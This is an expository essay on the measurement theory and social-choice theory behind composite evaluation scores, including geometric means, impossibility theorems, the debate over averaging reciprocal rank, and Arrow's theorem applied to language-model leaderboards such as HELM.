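The geometric mean still involves a value judgement, because with equal exponents, doubling the speed on one test makes up for halving it on the other. An evaluator who cares more about one test can give it a larger exponent. Unlike the effect of a weight in a sum, the effect of an exponent does not depend on the units.

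In *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, Weymark and Tsui (1997) proved the corresponding result for orderings. If all values are positive, every continuous ordering that satisfies weak Pareto and stays the same when each metric's unit is changed separately ranks systems by a product of powers of their values, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function. If values may be positive, zero or negative, one metric alone must determine the ranking.

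Zero matters because it stays at zero under every change of unit, which allows an argument much like the one about ties. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) uses this argument to give a shorter proof. Let O be a system with 0 on both metrics. Changing a metric's unit multiplies its values by a positive number, which never changes their sign, so all systems with a positive value on the first metric and a negative value on the second must rank on the same side of O. If they rank above O, the first metric takes priority in comparisons with O.

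Suppose instead that neither metric takes priority, so that every system with one positive and one negative value ranks below O. By weak Pareto, (0, −1) and (−δ, 0) also rank below O for any positive δ. By continuity, (0, −1) ranks below (−δ, 0) if δ is small enough, and (−δ, 0) ranks below (0, −ε) if ε is small enough. Multiplying the second metric by ε moves (0, −1) to (0, −ε) and leaves (−δ, 0) in place, so (0, −ε) must rank below (−δ, 0), which contradicts the previous ranking. One metric therefore takes priority in comparisons with O, and Nebel extends this to all other comparisons.

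A product is also zero whenever one of its values is zero, whatever the others are. Values of 0 and 5 therefore have the same product as values of 0 and 9, although the second pair dominates the first. Weymark and Tsui found that no continuous ordering satisfies strong Pareto when values can be zero.

Using a geometric mean doesn't make it valid to combine an automatic score with a grade either, because the grade isn't on a ratio scale. The table below shows the geometric means for the four systems from the earlier example, with the same two codings of fair, good and excellent.

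| System | Automatic score | Human grade | Geometric mean, grades coded 0/50/100 | Geometric mean, grades coded 90/95/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | Fair | 0 | 84.9 |
| B | 70 | Good | 59.2 | 81.5 |
| C | 60 | Excellent | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| D | 55 | Fair | 0 | 70.4 |

The order of A, B and C reverses, as it did with the arithmetic mean. The first coding also makes A tie with D, although A dominates D.

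### Environmental and development indices

Indices of environmental quality face this problem because they combine quantities with unrelated units. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* therefore applies the test of meaningfulness to sustainability indices. According to Ebert and Welsch's *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität* (2003), many indicators in use can lead to contradictory conclusions about the state of the environment. In *Meaningful environmental indices* (2004), they applied social choice theory to such indices and found that arithmetic means mostly fail the test, while geometric means can pass it.

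Suppose a region's emissions of one pollutant fall from 10 to 8 units in a year, while those of another rise from 4 to 5.5. The total falls from 14 to 13.5, which suggests an improvement. If the second pollutant is measured in a unit ten times smaller, its figures become 40 and 55, and the total rises from 50 to 63. The product of the two pollutants' figures rises by 10% with either unit, from 40 to 44 or from 400 to 440. An index based on the product therefore indicates a worsening in both cases. Whether that is right depends on whether equal percentage changes in the two pollutants matter equally.

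The United Nations changed its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, from an arithmetic to a geometric average. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019), in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, say the geometric form is more robust to rescaling on ratio scales, penalizes inequality among the indicators and gives diminishing returns to each one. Raising an indicator from 10 to 20 doubles its factor in the product, but raising it from 80 to 90 increases the factor by only an eighth.

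This robustness holds for changes of unit but not for changes of zero point. The Human Development Index subtracts a minimum from each indicator before averaging, such as 20 years from life expectancy. A different minimum changes the ratios between countries and can change their order. The same caution applies when an evaluator subtracts a baseline, such as the accuracy of random guessing, from a benchmark score.

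### Mixed scales and groups of metrics

Many evaluations have more than two metrics, some of which share a scale. For example, two panels of readers may grade on the same five-point scale, and two automatic tests may measure speed in the same unit. Anna Khmelnitskaya, a mathematician who works on social choice, studied the case where metrics can be compared within a group that shares a scale but not between groups.

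Her theorems are about people's welfare, but the mathematics is more general. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, point out that one can read the framework as a theory of decisions with several objectives. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, replace people with the dimensions of a concept such as democracy or biodiversity. In an evaluation, metrics replace people and systems replace social alternatives.

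Hedden and Nebel's version of the theorem assumes at least three systems and at least two groups of metrics, with no comparison possible between groups. Each group has one of seven scale types. The scale can be ordinal, with or without comparisons between metrics in the group. It can be an interval scale with nothing in common, a common unit, or a common unit and zero. Or it can be a ratio scale, with or without a common unit. The theorem has these premises:

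- The result is a complete and transitive ordering, so any two systems are either ranked or tied, and there are no cycles.
- The method gives an ordering for every possible set of values (unrestricted domain).
- Two systems with the same value on every metric tie (Pareto indifference).
- The order of two systems depends only on their own values and not on those of any other system (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
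- A system that is better on every metric ranks higher (weak Pareto).
- Sufficiently small changes in values don't reverse a strict ranking (continuity).
- Recoding each group separately, in any way that its scale type admits, leaves the order unchanged (invariance).

The ordering therefore depends on one group alone, and the other groups cannot break ties. If the metrics within that group are not comparable with each other, the ordering depends on only one of them.

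In their proof, Hedden and Nebel first consider systems whose values are equal within each group, so that each group acts as one metric. All seven scale types permit multiplying each group's values by a different positive number. The groups therefore meet the conditions of Weymark and Tsui's theorem for ratio scales with values of any sign, so one group's values must determine the result.

The rest of the proof extends this to systems with unequal values within groups. Any system can be compared with two versions of itself, one with all values outside the deciding group raised to the highest of them, and one with those values all lowered to the lowest. By weak Pareto and continuity, the original system cannot rank above the raised version or below the lowered one. Hedden and Nebel show that these two versions tie, so the original ties with both. Values outside the deciding group therefore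 make no difference.

An early version of the theorem, in *Social Choice Problems with Different Scales of Individual Welfares Measurement* (Khmelnitskaya, 1996), covered combinations of ordinal and interval scales. *Social choice with independent subgroup utility scales* (Weymark and Khmelnitskaya, 2000) showed that if no comparisons between groups are possible, every continuous ordering that satisfies weak Pareto depends on only one group. That group's scale type determines which orderings are available. For example, the evaluator can rank systems by the lower of the two panels' grades if the panels decide, or by the sum of the two speed tests' results if the speed tests decide.

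Khmelnitskaya (2002), in *Social welfare functions for different subgroup utility scales*, added ratio scales and translation scales, which have a fixed unit and an arbitrary zero. She found an exception when more than one group has a ratio or translation scale, in which case these groups can jointly determine the ranking. On translation scales, a weighted sum gives the same ranking wherever each zero is placed, because moving the zeros adds the same constant to every system's total. Positive ratio scales behave the same way after taking logarithms, since log(kx) = log k + log x, so a geometric mean, which ranks systems by their average logarithm, also keeps the ranking unchanged. Hedden and Nebel's version has no such exception because it leaves out translation scales and allows zero and negative values on ratio scales.

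An evaluator can merge speed and battery life, two positive ratio scales, into a geometric mean, but this exception does not extend to ordinal grades. If the evaluator adds readers' grades as a third metric on an independent scale, the theorem implies that the grades either determine the order alone or have no effect on it.

### Ranking by one metric first

The simplest way to use both metrics is a lexicographic order, in which the evaluator ranks systems by one metric and uses the other only to break ties. This method satisfies strong Pareto, and its ranking stays the same under every separate recoding because it uses only the order within each metric. However, it is not continuous. If two systems both have an automatic score of 80, the one with the better grade ranks higher, but it would rank lower if its automatic score dropped by even a thousandth of a point.

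People have defended such priorities on some questions. Hedden and Nebel cite "My Favorite Theory", a view about moral uncertainty. It holds that someone who is unsure which moral theory is true should follow the one they find most credible, and consult the next only if the first ranks the options equally. In other cases a strict priority gives absurd results. The philosopher David Lewis held that the laws of nature belong to the true theory with the best balance of simplicity and informational strength. Putting simplicity first would leave only truths of logic as laws, while putting strength first would include every fact in an almanac.

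Without continuity, an ordering can also alternate between groups of metrics. With grades from two panels and results from two speed tests, an evaluator could rank systems by their lower grade, break ties by total speed, and break any remaining ties by the higher grade. Neither group has complete priority over the other, but the smallest difference in the lower grade still outweighs any difference in speed. Hedden and Nebel consider such discontinuities extreme for many concepts. They also note that no ordering can treat two groups symmetrically if the other premises and strong Pareto hold. An evaluator who wants to give grades and speed equal weight must therefore reject some premise besides continuity.

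### Premises that a dissenter could drop

Anyone who wants several metrics on independent scales to count must reject at least one premise of the theorem. Each has a different cost:

- Without completeness, an evaluator can rank systems only where one dominates another and leave the other pairs unordered.
- Without transitivity, the majority of metrics can decide each pair. With three or more metrics this can produce cycles, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X.
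- An evaluator who needs only a winner can do without a full ordering. Hedden and Nebel suspect that a similar impossibility theorem applies to this case.
- Restricting the domain excludes sets of values that cannot occur. The philosopher Michael Morreau argues, for instance, that a scientific theory could not have been simpler than it is. Hedden and Nebel reply that a similar theorem holds even for a single known set of facts if the alternatives are varied enough and only their values on the metrics matter.
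- Without Pareto indifference, something besides the metrics can affect the order. Morreau suggests that simplicity may count for more in physics than in ecology. Hedden and Nebel suspect that such cases show that a more fundamental dimension is missing.
- Without independence of irrelevant alternatives, an evaluator can average ranks, which depend on the other systems in the comparison. The premise is also central to Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem on merging individual preferences.
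- Weak Pareto fails for a metric with an ideal value, such as the length of an answer, because more is better only up to a point. Measuring closeness to the ideal restores it.
- Without continuity, lexicographic orders become available.
- An evaluator can reject the assumption that groups are incomparable by stating how many points of automatic score a grade step is worth. Hedden and Nebel doubt that such comparisons make sense for many concepts, such as how much a person knows and how much pleasure they feel.
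- Rejecting invariance is Hedden and Nebel's own solution, since they hold that a change in how good systems are differs from a change in the numbers that represent it.

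## The case that averages are legitimate once scores have a stated value

Many statisticians reject Stevens's rule that a scale's type determines which statistics one may use. They judge an average by whether it answers the question being asked. Gaito (1980), in *Measurement Scales and Statistics*, called the rule a misconception and reported knowing of no mathematical statistician who agreed with it.

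The best-known argument on this side is a story in Lord's *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). A professor teaches students never to add up test scores, because they are ordinal, but secretly calculates their means. After retiring, the professor sells shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine. The first-year team buys 1,600 and complains that its numbers are too low and that the second-year team is laughing. A statistician averages all the numbers that went into the machine and gets 54.3, with a standard deviation of 16. The first-years' numbers average 50.3.

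The professor protests that shirt numbers are only names. The statistician replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from." The mean of 1,600 random draws has a standard deviation of 16 divided by the square root of 1,600, or 0.4. The gap of 4 is ten times that. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, the chance of a gap this large is below 1%. The professor then draws over a billion random samples of 1,600, and only two have a mean that far from 54.3. The average, though supposedly forbidden for shirt numbers, shows that someone almost certainly tampered with the machine.

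Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, answer that the story fits Stevens's rule after all. The shirt numbers are nominal as labels for players, but the statistician's conclusion is about the machine, and the mean measures how strongly the machine is biased towards low numbers. This bias is on an interval scale because drawing alternately from two machines gives a mean halfway between their separate means, so one can compare the sizes of differences in bias as well as rank the machines. They also point to a rarely cited follow-up from 1954, in which Lord accepted that conclusions about a property that is at best ordinal call for statistics that use only order, if those conclusions are meant to hold whatever scale is used.

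### The same number on several scales

If the shirt numbers are nominal for one question and interval for another, a column of data has no scale type of its own. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) make this argument in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, using a reception they attended where guests received consecutively numbered raffle tickets on arrival and number 126 won. A guest who checks whether her ticket is number 126 uses the number as a name, but if she then remarks that the room doesn't seem to hold 126 people, she uses it as a count. The holder of ticket 56 can conclude from the order alone that he came too early to win. If he also knew the rate at which guests arrived, he could work out from the gap of 70 tickets how much later he should have come.

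Zand Scholten and Borsboom do not consider this an objection to modern measurement theory, which allows the same numbers to represent different properties on different scales. It is an objection to textbooks and software that use a variable's scale type to determine which tests are permitted.

Scale type also doesn't always determine which average to use. Velleman and Wilkinson cite an observation from 1961 that the duration and the speed of a process are equally valid scales that can give different results. Suppose system X needs 1 minute for an easy task and 4 for a hard one, while system Y needs 2 minutes for each. Y has the lower mean time, 2 minutes against 2.5. But X has the higher mean speed, 37.5 tasks an hour (60 easy or 15 hard) against 30. Time and speed are both on ratio scales, so the choice between the two means depends only on their purpose. Someone with one task of each kind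 finishes sooner with Y, while someone who spends an hour on each kind gets more done with X.

The psychologist Louis Guttman wrote in 1977, in a passage quoted by Velleman and Wilkinson, "Permission is not required in data analysis." He wanted analysts to state a loss function instead, which specifies the penalty for each possible error. The mean is the best single summary of a set of numbers if the penalty grows with the square of the error, and the median is best if the penalty grows in proportion to the error.

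Velleman and Wilkinson also repeat an argument by the statistician John Tukey. An instrument with small calibration errors has slightly unequal steps, so on a strict reading its measurements are only ordinal. Treating them that way would discard most of their information to avoid a minor error. The argument is convincing when the errors are known to be small, but nobody knows how unequal the steps between readers' grades are.

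Velleman and Wilkinson would still use scale types as a check at the end of an analysis, asking what kind of scale a conclusion requires and whether the data could plausibly provide it. If the number on an animal's cage predicts the result of an experiment, the analyst shouldn't discard the finding just because cage numbers are labels. The high-numbered cages may have been on the top shelf, where conditions differed.

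### The dispute over reciprocal rank

Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued over the same issue for reciprocal rank, which scores a page of results by the position of the first relevant one. If that position is d, the score is 1/d, and a page with no relevant result scores 0. A page of three results can therefore score 0, 1/3, 1/2 or 1. Evaluators usually average these scores over many queries.

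Norbert Fuhr objected to this practice in 2017, and Ferrante and colleagues extended the objection to other measures. They hold that scores can be averaged only if they are on an interval scale, and that the intervals on such a scale must be equally spaced. *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures* (Giner, 2023) describes the underlying idea as requiring equal differences in score for equal steps between results. Reciprocal rank fails this requirement because moving the first relevant result from position 3 to 2 adds 1/6, while moving it from 2 to 1 adds 1/2.

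Ferrante and colleagues propose to replace each score with its place in the list of attainable scores, spread evenly from 0 to 1. The scores 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This can reverse a comparison, as in the following example with three queries:

| System | Positions of the first relevant result | Mean reciprocal rank | Mean after even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 3, 3 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
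| Y | 2, 2, 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Tetsuya Sakai defended a more lenient approach in 2020. According to Giner, Sakai objected that Fuhr's position doesn't explain why experiments find that measures agree with what users perceive as useful. Moffat (2023) argues in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* that evaluators may score result pages by any rule if they give a plausible reason why the scores reflect the benefit to users. For example, reciprocal rank suits users who value a first relevant result in position d at 1/d of the value of one in position 1.

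Moffat makes the case with salaries. A department has two junior professors on $700 a week, three assistant professors on $750, one associate professor on $850 and two full professors on $1,000. Their mean salary is $812.50. Academic ranks are ordinal, so there is no average professor, but the $812.50 is an average of salaries. When Moffat asked Nicola Ferro, one of the opponents, about this example, Ferro replied that averaging is inappropriate if no other salaries exist, because the numbers don't come from an interval scale.

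Moffat finds the consequences of that answer odd. The four salaries are unevenly spaced because nobody can earn $800, $900 or $950. If the university introduced small bonuses that made those amounts possible, the objection would presumably disappear, even if none of the eight professors received one. In Moffat's view, equal spacing is a property of the ruler, and the objects measured can lie anywhere along it.

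Moffat is right about salaries. Stevens defines a scale's type by its admissible transformations, which don't depend on which values occur. Temperatures of 10, 11 and 15 degrees are on an interval scale even though the gaps between them are unequal. Dollars also have an independent meaning, since an extra $50 buys the same goods whichever professor receives it.

Reciprocal rank has no such independent unit. The formula 1/d makes a move from rank 2 to rank 1 worth three times as much as a move from 3 to 2, but it doesn't establish that users gain three times as much. Moffat adds that a score of zero means a useless page, which puts the scores on a ratio scale within the chosen rule, but a fixed zero doesn't determine the spacing. Squaring the scores 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 gives 0, 1/9, 1/4 and 1, which keeps the zero and the order but changes the spacing. Even spacing is no better supported, because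 it assumes that every step between attainable scores benefits users equally, and counting the steps provides no evidence of that.

Moffat concedes that result pages have no natural order, so nobody can average them or even find their median. For example, of two pages with five results each, one has relevant results only in positions 1 and 2, and the other only in positions 3, 4 and 5. The first page scores higher on reciprocal rank (1 against 0.33), but the second scores higher on precision, the share of results that are relevant (0.6 against 0.4). Moffat also accepts that every average depends on the scoring rule, and regards different rules as measuring different things. Ferrante and colleagues concede that they don't know whether decades of research have produced questionable results, although their experiments found that spacing the scores evenly changes some conclusions. They propose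 even spacing as a way to make the scores suitable for averaging, but warn that the number of relevant documents for a query and the length of the results list can still make averages across queries problematic.

They still disagree about whether even spacing preserves the assumptions about users built into each measure. Ferrante and colleagues say it does. Moffat says it replaces them, because the new scores imply a different user, for whom position 2 is worth two thirds of position 1 instead of half. The arithmetic supports Moffat, since even spacing keeps the order of the scores but changes their ratios, and the assumptions lay in the ratios.

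The disagreement affected peer review. Moffat reports that in November 2022 the organizers of a European conference on information retrieval asked senior reviewers to check papers against guidelines that described reciprocal rank as difficult to interpret as an interval scale. Giner thinks the two camps rely on different theories of measurement. One requires numbers to mirror relations among the things measured, while the other resembles the operational view, in which the procedure for assigning numbers defines what they measure.

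### Real changes and changes of scale

Hedden and Nebel argue that the impossibility theorem in the previous section relies on too restrictive a conception of measurement, because it treats real changes in performance like changes in the numbers that represent performance. Their objection matters here because a stated value would be of little use if the theorem ruled out every balanced composite.

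This happens in the proof for two metrics. The proof started from a tie between A and B, recoded B's score and grade from 70 and 2 to 75 and 3 without changing A's, and concluded that A must also tie with a better system.

If the recoding only changes the scales, however, 75 and 3 describe the same performance that 70 and 2 did before, so neither pair is better. Ranking them by size is like saying 50 degrees Fahrenheit is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, when the two temperatures are equal. If 75 and 3 instead describe a better system on the original scales, B's tie with A is no reason to expect this system to tie with A too. Hedden and Nebel conclude that two of the theorem's premises are plausible only on incompatible readings. Independence of irrelevant alternatives makes sense if the same number always means the same performance, and invariance makes sense if it doesn't.

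Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, identified the problem in theories of social welfare. They compare two policies, x and y, for a society of two people. The rule is to choose the policy with the higher total welfare, unless someone falls below a minimum, in which case the worst-off person has priority. The table sets the minimum at 30 for illustration.

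| Situation | Welfare under x | Welfare under y | Minimum | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 and 70 | 50 and 50 | 30 | x |
| Everyone's welfare halves | 20 and 35 | 25 and 25 | 30 | y |
| Welfare stays halved, and the unit is now half as large | 40 and 70 | 50 and 50 | 60 | y |

The top and bottom rows contain the same welfare numbers but describe different lives, so it is reasonable to rank the policies differently. The standard framework can't, because it uses only the welfare numbers. Morreau and Weymark therefore add the scale, which consists of the possible values, their order and an interpretation that gives each value its meaning. A ranking must stay the same when only the scale changes, as it does between the lower two rows. Conditions such as independence of irrelevant alternatives apply only to comparisons on the same scale.

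In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel (2023) goes further and replaces the numbers with the properties they represent, such as a mass in place of "5". This allows rules that use only order and still violate the old invariance condition. For instance, a collector who accepts only minerals above a certain hardness doesn't need to know how much harder one mineral is than another. Similarly, an evaluator could count how many of two standards each system meets, say an automatic score of 65 and a grade of good. B meets both, A and C meet one each, and D meets neither. The rule requires no exchange rate between score and grade, but someone has to defend the standards.

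Hedden and Nebel mention that keeping the stronger invariance condition makes for simpler rules, and that without it the correct ranking might depend on differences nobody can detect. Nebel grants that, all else being equal, a theory that satisfies the condition is preferable. But these arguments for the condition are far more contentious than the truism that switching from pounds to kilograms shouldn't change a ranking.

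The reply removes an obstacle to composite scores without recommending any. As an example of what becomes possible, Hedden and Nebel describe a rule that assigns numbers to the degrees of an ordinal dimension, picks a unit for each of the other dimensions, and adds everything up. They don't claim that this rule is attractive for any concept. An evaluator who adopts a similar rule has to justify both the numbers and the units.

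### Weights as exchange rates

The weight of a metric in a composite score works like a price per unit, which has to change when the unit changes. Rice at €2.20 per kilogram costs about €1.00 per pound, so a bag of 5 kilograms, or about 11 pounds, costs €11 either way. A shopkeeper who switched to pounds but still charged €2.20 per unit would ask for about €24. Having to convert the price doesn't make the cost of rice meaningless.

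Suppose a composite adds an automatic score s to a grade g with weight w:

composite = s + wg

If someone replaces g by ag + b, with a positive, the weight must become w/a. The new composite is then s + wg + wb/a. The last term is the same for every system, so the ranking doesn't change. What stays fixed is the exchange rate, meaning the number of points of automatic score that offset one grade step:

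| Coding of fair/good/excellent | Weight of the grade | Points per grade step | Order of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/50/100 | 1 | 50 | C, B, A |
| 90/95/100 | 10 | 50 | C, B, A |
| 0/1/2 | 50 | 50 | C, B, A |
| 90/95/100 | 1 | 5 | A, B, C |

The result in the running example reversed because the coding changed from 0/50/100 to 90/95/100 while the weight stayed at 1. This cut the value of a grade step from 50 points to 5, just as the careless shopkeeper more than doubled the price of rice. On Morreau and Weymark's account, the evaluator's values changed along with the numbers, so this was more than a change of scale.

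The comparison with prices is limited because a market sets the price of rice, which anyone can look up, but no market sets the value of a grade step. Assigning a step a weight of 1 states its value without giving anyone a reason to accept it. Ordinal grades also need a separate value for each step.

### What would justify either coding

Suppose that the four systems translate texts of 100 sentences, that the automatic score is the number of correct sentences, and that an agency has an editor make every text fully correct and excellent in style. Each wrong sentence takes six minutes to fix. If raising the style by one grade takes 30 minutes, a grade step is worth five sentences, as in 90/95/100. If the agency translates advertising, raising the style by one grade might take 300 minutes, which would make a step worth 50 sentences, as in 0/50/100. In a third agency, going from fair to good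 takes 180 minutes and going from good to excellent takes 30, so the first step is worth 30 sentences and the second is worth five.

| System | Wrong sentences | Style | Editing minutes at 30 per step | Editing minutes at 300 per step | Editing minutes at 180, then 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | Fair | 180 | 720 | 330 |
| B | 30 | Good | 210 | 480 | 210 |
| C | 40 | Excellent | 240 | 240 | 240 |
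| D | 45 | Fair | 330 | 870 | 480 |

Each agency has a different best system, and each can defend its choice by timing its editors. Claims based on these times also pass the strict test. "A's texts take this editor less time to finish than C's" stays true however anyone renumbers the grades, because the step from fair to good takes the same number of minutes whatever numbers replace 90 and 95. If each step takes 30 minutes, the editor can also say that A's texts take three quarters as long as C's, since time is on a ratio scale.

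The defence still depends on assumptions that could be false. Adding up the minutes is valid only if the fortieth error takes as long to fix as the first and correcting sentences doesn't also improve the style. If the editor retranslates any text with more than 35 errors, the time per error isn't constant. Editing time may also fail to reflect what matters most, such as the seriousness of a mistranslated dosage in a medical leaflet.

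Moffat's requirement of a plausible argument rules out little in such cases, because someone could argue plausibly for 5 points per step or for 50. Evidence about editors or users narrows the range more, and it needn't produce an exact figure. With evenly spaced grades, the order of A, B and C changes only at 10 points per step, so an agency that knows its rate is between 20 and 60 can be confident that C is best.

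This also means that Velleman and Wilkinson's final check can be applied to a specific assumption. If the grades are evenly spaced, anyone who reports that C has the highest average assumes that each step in readers' approval is worth more than 10 correct sentences. For a public leaderboard, there may be no good answer to whether that is reasonable, because some readers will edit the texts, some will publish them unread and some only want the gist. If their rates fall on both sides of 10, no single average can rank A, B and C for all of them.

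## Turning every metric into a ranking

When readers disagree about how many correct sentences a grade step is worth, an evaluator can try to combine the scores without setting that value. The automatic score and the grades each rank the systems, and a voting rule can combine the two rankings as ballots. Recoding fair, good and excellent never changes a ballot, so 0/50/100 and 90/95/100 give the same result. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) defines a metric as anything that ranks the alternatives and applies the same methods to language models and hospitals.

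Each ballot must still be based on a meaningful comparison. Ranking the systems by median grade is meaningful, but ranking them by mean grade, as *MedHELM* does on free-text task sets, generally isn't.

### Average rank, Borda count and mean win rate

The simplest rule averages each system's ranks across the metrics. Tied systems share the mean of the ranks they occupy, so A and D, which both have a fair grade, each get 3.5.

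| System | Automatic score | Human grade | Rank by score | Rank by grade | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | Fair | 1 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| B | 70 | Good | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 60 | Excellent | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 55 | Fair | 4 | 3.5 | 3.75 |

The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1781, gives a system one point for every rival it beats on a metric and half a point for every tie. With n systems, rank r earns n − r points. The mean win rate divides the points by the number of rivals and averages over the metrics:

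mean win rate = (n − average rank) / (n − 1)

All three rules therefore produce the same order. B and C have a mean win rate of 67%, A has 58% and D has 8%. The equivalence depends on counting a tie as half a win. *MedHELM* counts a tie as a full win, which would raise A to 67%, level with B and C.

The other three systems all dominate D, so it might seem irrelevant to the contest for first place. Yet without D, the average ranks of A, B and C are all exactly 2. B and C beat D on both metrics, while A beats it on one and ties with it on the other, so D's presence costs A half a point. Now suppose that the evaluator replaces D with a system E that has an automatic score of 75 and a fair grade. A dominates E, but this time A benefits:

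| System | Average rank with D | Average rank with neither | Average rank with E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.25 | 2 | 2.25 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| D | 3.75 | | |
| E | | | 2.75 |

The scores and grades of A, B and C are the same in every column. Average rank still has an exchange rate, since one place on the automatic score offsets one place on the grades. The number of points a place is worth depends on which systems are compared. The 10 points between A and B on the automatic score count for two places instead of one when E scores between them.

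The same thing happens on real leaderboards. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) studied HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a family of Stanford benchmarks that ranked models by mean win rate at the time. It found that removing a low-ranked model could change which model came first.

### Pairwise majority and the Kemeny ranking

Pairwise majority compares two systems at a time. X beats Y if more metrics favour X than favour Y, and no other system can affect the outcome. In the running example, A, B and C all tie with each other, one metric against one, and all three beat D. With only two metrics, any conflict between them produces a tie. The ties can also be inconsistent. For example, C ties with both A and E, but A beats E.

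A third metric breaks the ties but can create cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a cycle in HELM's results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. The table shows three models' results in formal logic. Lower values are better for time and length.

| Model | Accuracy | Time in seconds | Output length in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
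| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Every model loses to another on two of the three metrics, so ranking any of them first contradicts a majority of the metrics. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

The Kemeny ranking is the complete order that contradicts the metrics least. To find it, an evaluator takes each possible order of the systems, counts for every pair how many metrics put the two the other way round, and adds up the counts. Consider the order GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5:

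1. Only time puts Qwen1.5 ahead of GPT-4, which makes one contradiction.
2. Only length puts GPT-3.5 ahead of Qwen1.5, which makes another.
3. Both time and length put GPT-3.5 ahead of GPT-4, which brings the total to four.

Starting the cycle from Qwen1.5 or GPT-3.5 also gives four contradictions, and the other three orders give five. Three rankings therefore tie for best, each with a different winner. When majorities produce a strict order without cycles, the Kemeny ranking is that order. In the running example, all six orders of A, B and C are equally good as long as D comes last.

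Checking every possible order soon becomes impractical, since even ten systems can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Procaccia and colleagues mention that Colombo and colleagues proposed using the Borda count as an approximation.

### Arrow's theorem

Each of these rules has a defect, and a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows why no other rule for combining several rankings into one can avoid them all. Gordienko and colleagues apply the theorem by treating metrics as voters and systems as candidates. With at least two metrics and at least three systems, no rule can produce a complete and transitive order from every possible combination of rankings (universal domain) and also satisfy weak Pareto, independence of irrelevant alternatives and non-dictatorship. Because the rule uses only rankings, independence now means that the order of X and Y depends only on how each metric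 orders those two. Non-dictatorship means that no single metric always decides the order of every pair.

To prove the result for two metrics, suppose the automatic score ranks A above B, the grades rank B above A, and the rule ranks A above B. Add a system X so that the automatic order is A, B, X and the grade order is B, X, A. By independence, the rule still ranks A above B. Both metrics rank B above X, so by weak Pareto the rule does too, and by transitivity it ranks A above X. The grades rank X above A, so the rule has again followed the automatic score where the two metrics conflict. Similar steps show that it does so for every pair of systems.

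Declaring A and B tied doesn't help. Since B ranks above X, the tie would put A above X. If the automatic order then becomes A, X, B and the grade order becomes X, B, A, A still ranks above X by independence, and X ranks above B by weak Pareto, so A must rank above B. But neither metric has changed its order of A and B, so independence requires them to remain tied, which is a contradiction.

Average rank violates independence, as the example with D and E showed. Pairwise majority satisfies independence but can produce cycles. The Kemeny ranking avoids cycles but, like average rank, violates independence. Khmelnitskaya's theorem implies a similar limitation for metrics that keep their numerical values but have no common scale.

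Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied Arrow's theorem to benchmarks by treating each task, rather than each metric, as a voter. They found a trade-off between diversity and stability. The more the tasks' rankings of the models differ, the more sensitive the overall ranking is to irrelevant changes.

### When the metrics are orderly enough

Gordienko and colleagues reject universal domain as unreasonable for benchmarks, because metrics are related in systematic ways. A larger model tends to be both more accurate and slower, for instance, so some combinations of rankings may never occur. They first measured how often the problems arise on HELM's version of MMLU:

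- In 51 of the 57 subjects, they found at least one majority cycle. They searched every set of three metrics from a list of six, which included accuracy, running time and output length, and looked for any three models that formed a cycle.
- In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of two others. They ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, then added a sixteenth.

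In high school world history, the sixteenth model was Llama-2, which was less accurate than all the others. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it moved Claude down one place on time and left GPT-3.5's place on time unchanged. Claude fell from third to fifth overall, behind GPT-3.5.

The first figure shows that cycles exist in most subjects, but not that a typical comparison contains one. With about 20 models, each subject has over 20,000 combinations of three metrics and three models, and a subject counted if any one of them produced a cycle. In a separate test, Gordienko and colleagues checked 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics. Majorities gave a transitive ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

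They identify three conditions that guarantee such a ranking. The best known is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black introduced in 1948. It requires a line on which all the systems can be placed so that every metric has one favourite and likes systems less the further they lie from it in either direction. The results for the MMLU subject of human aging meet this condition:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
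|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 Preview | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Preview |
| Length | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Preview |

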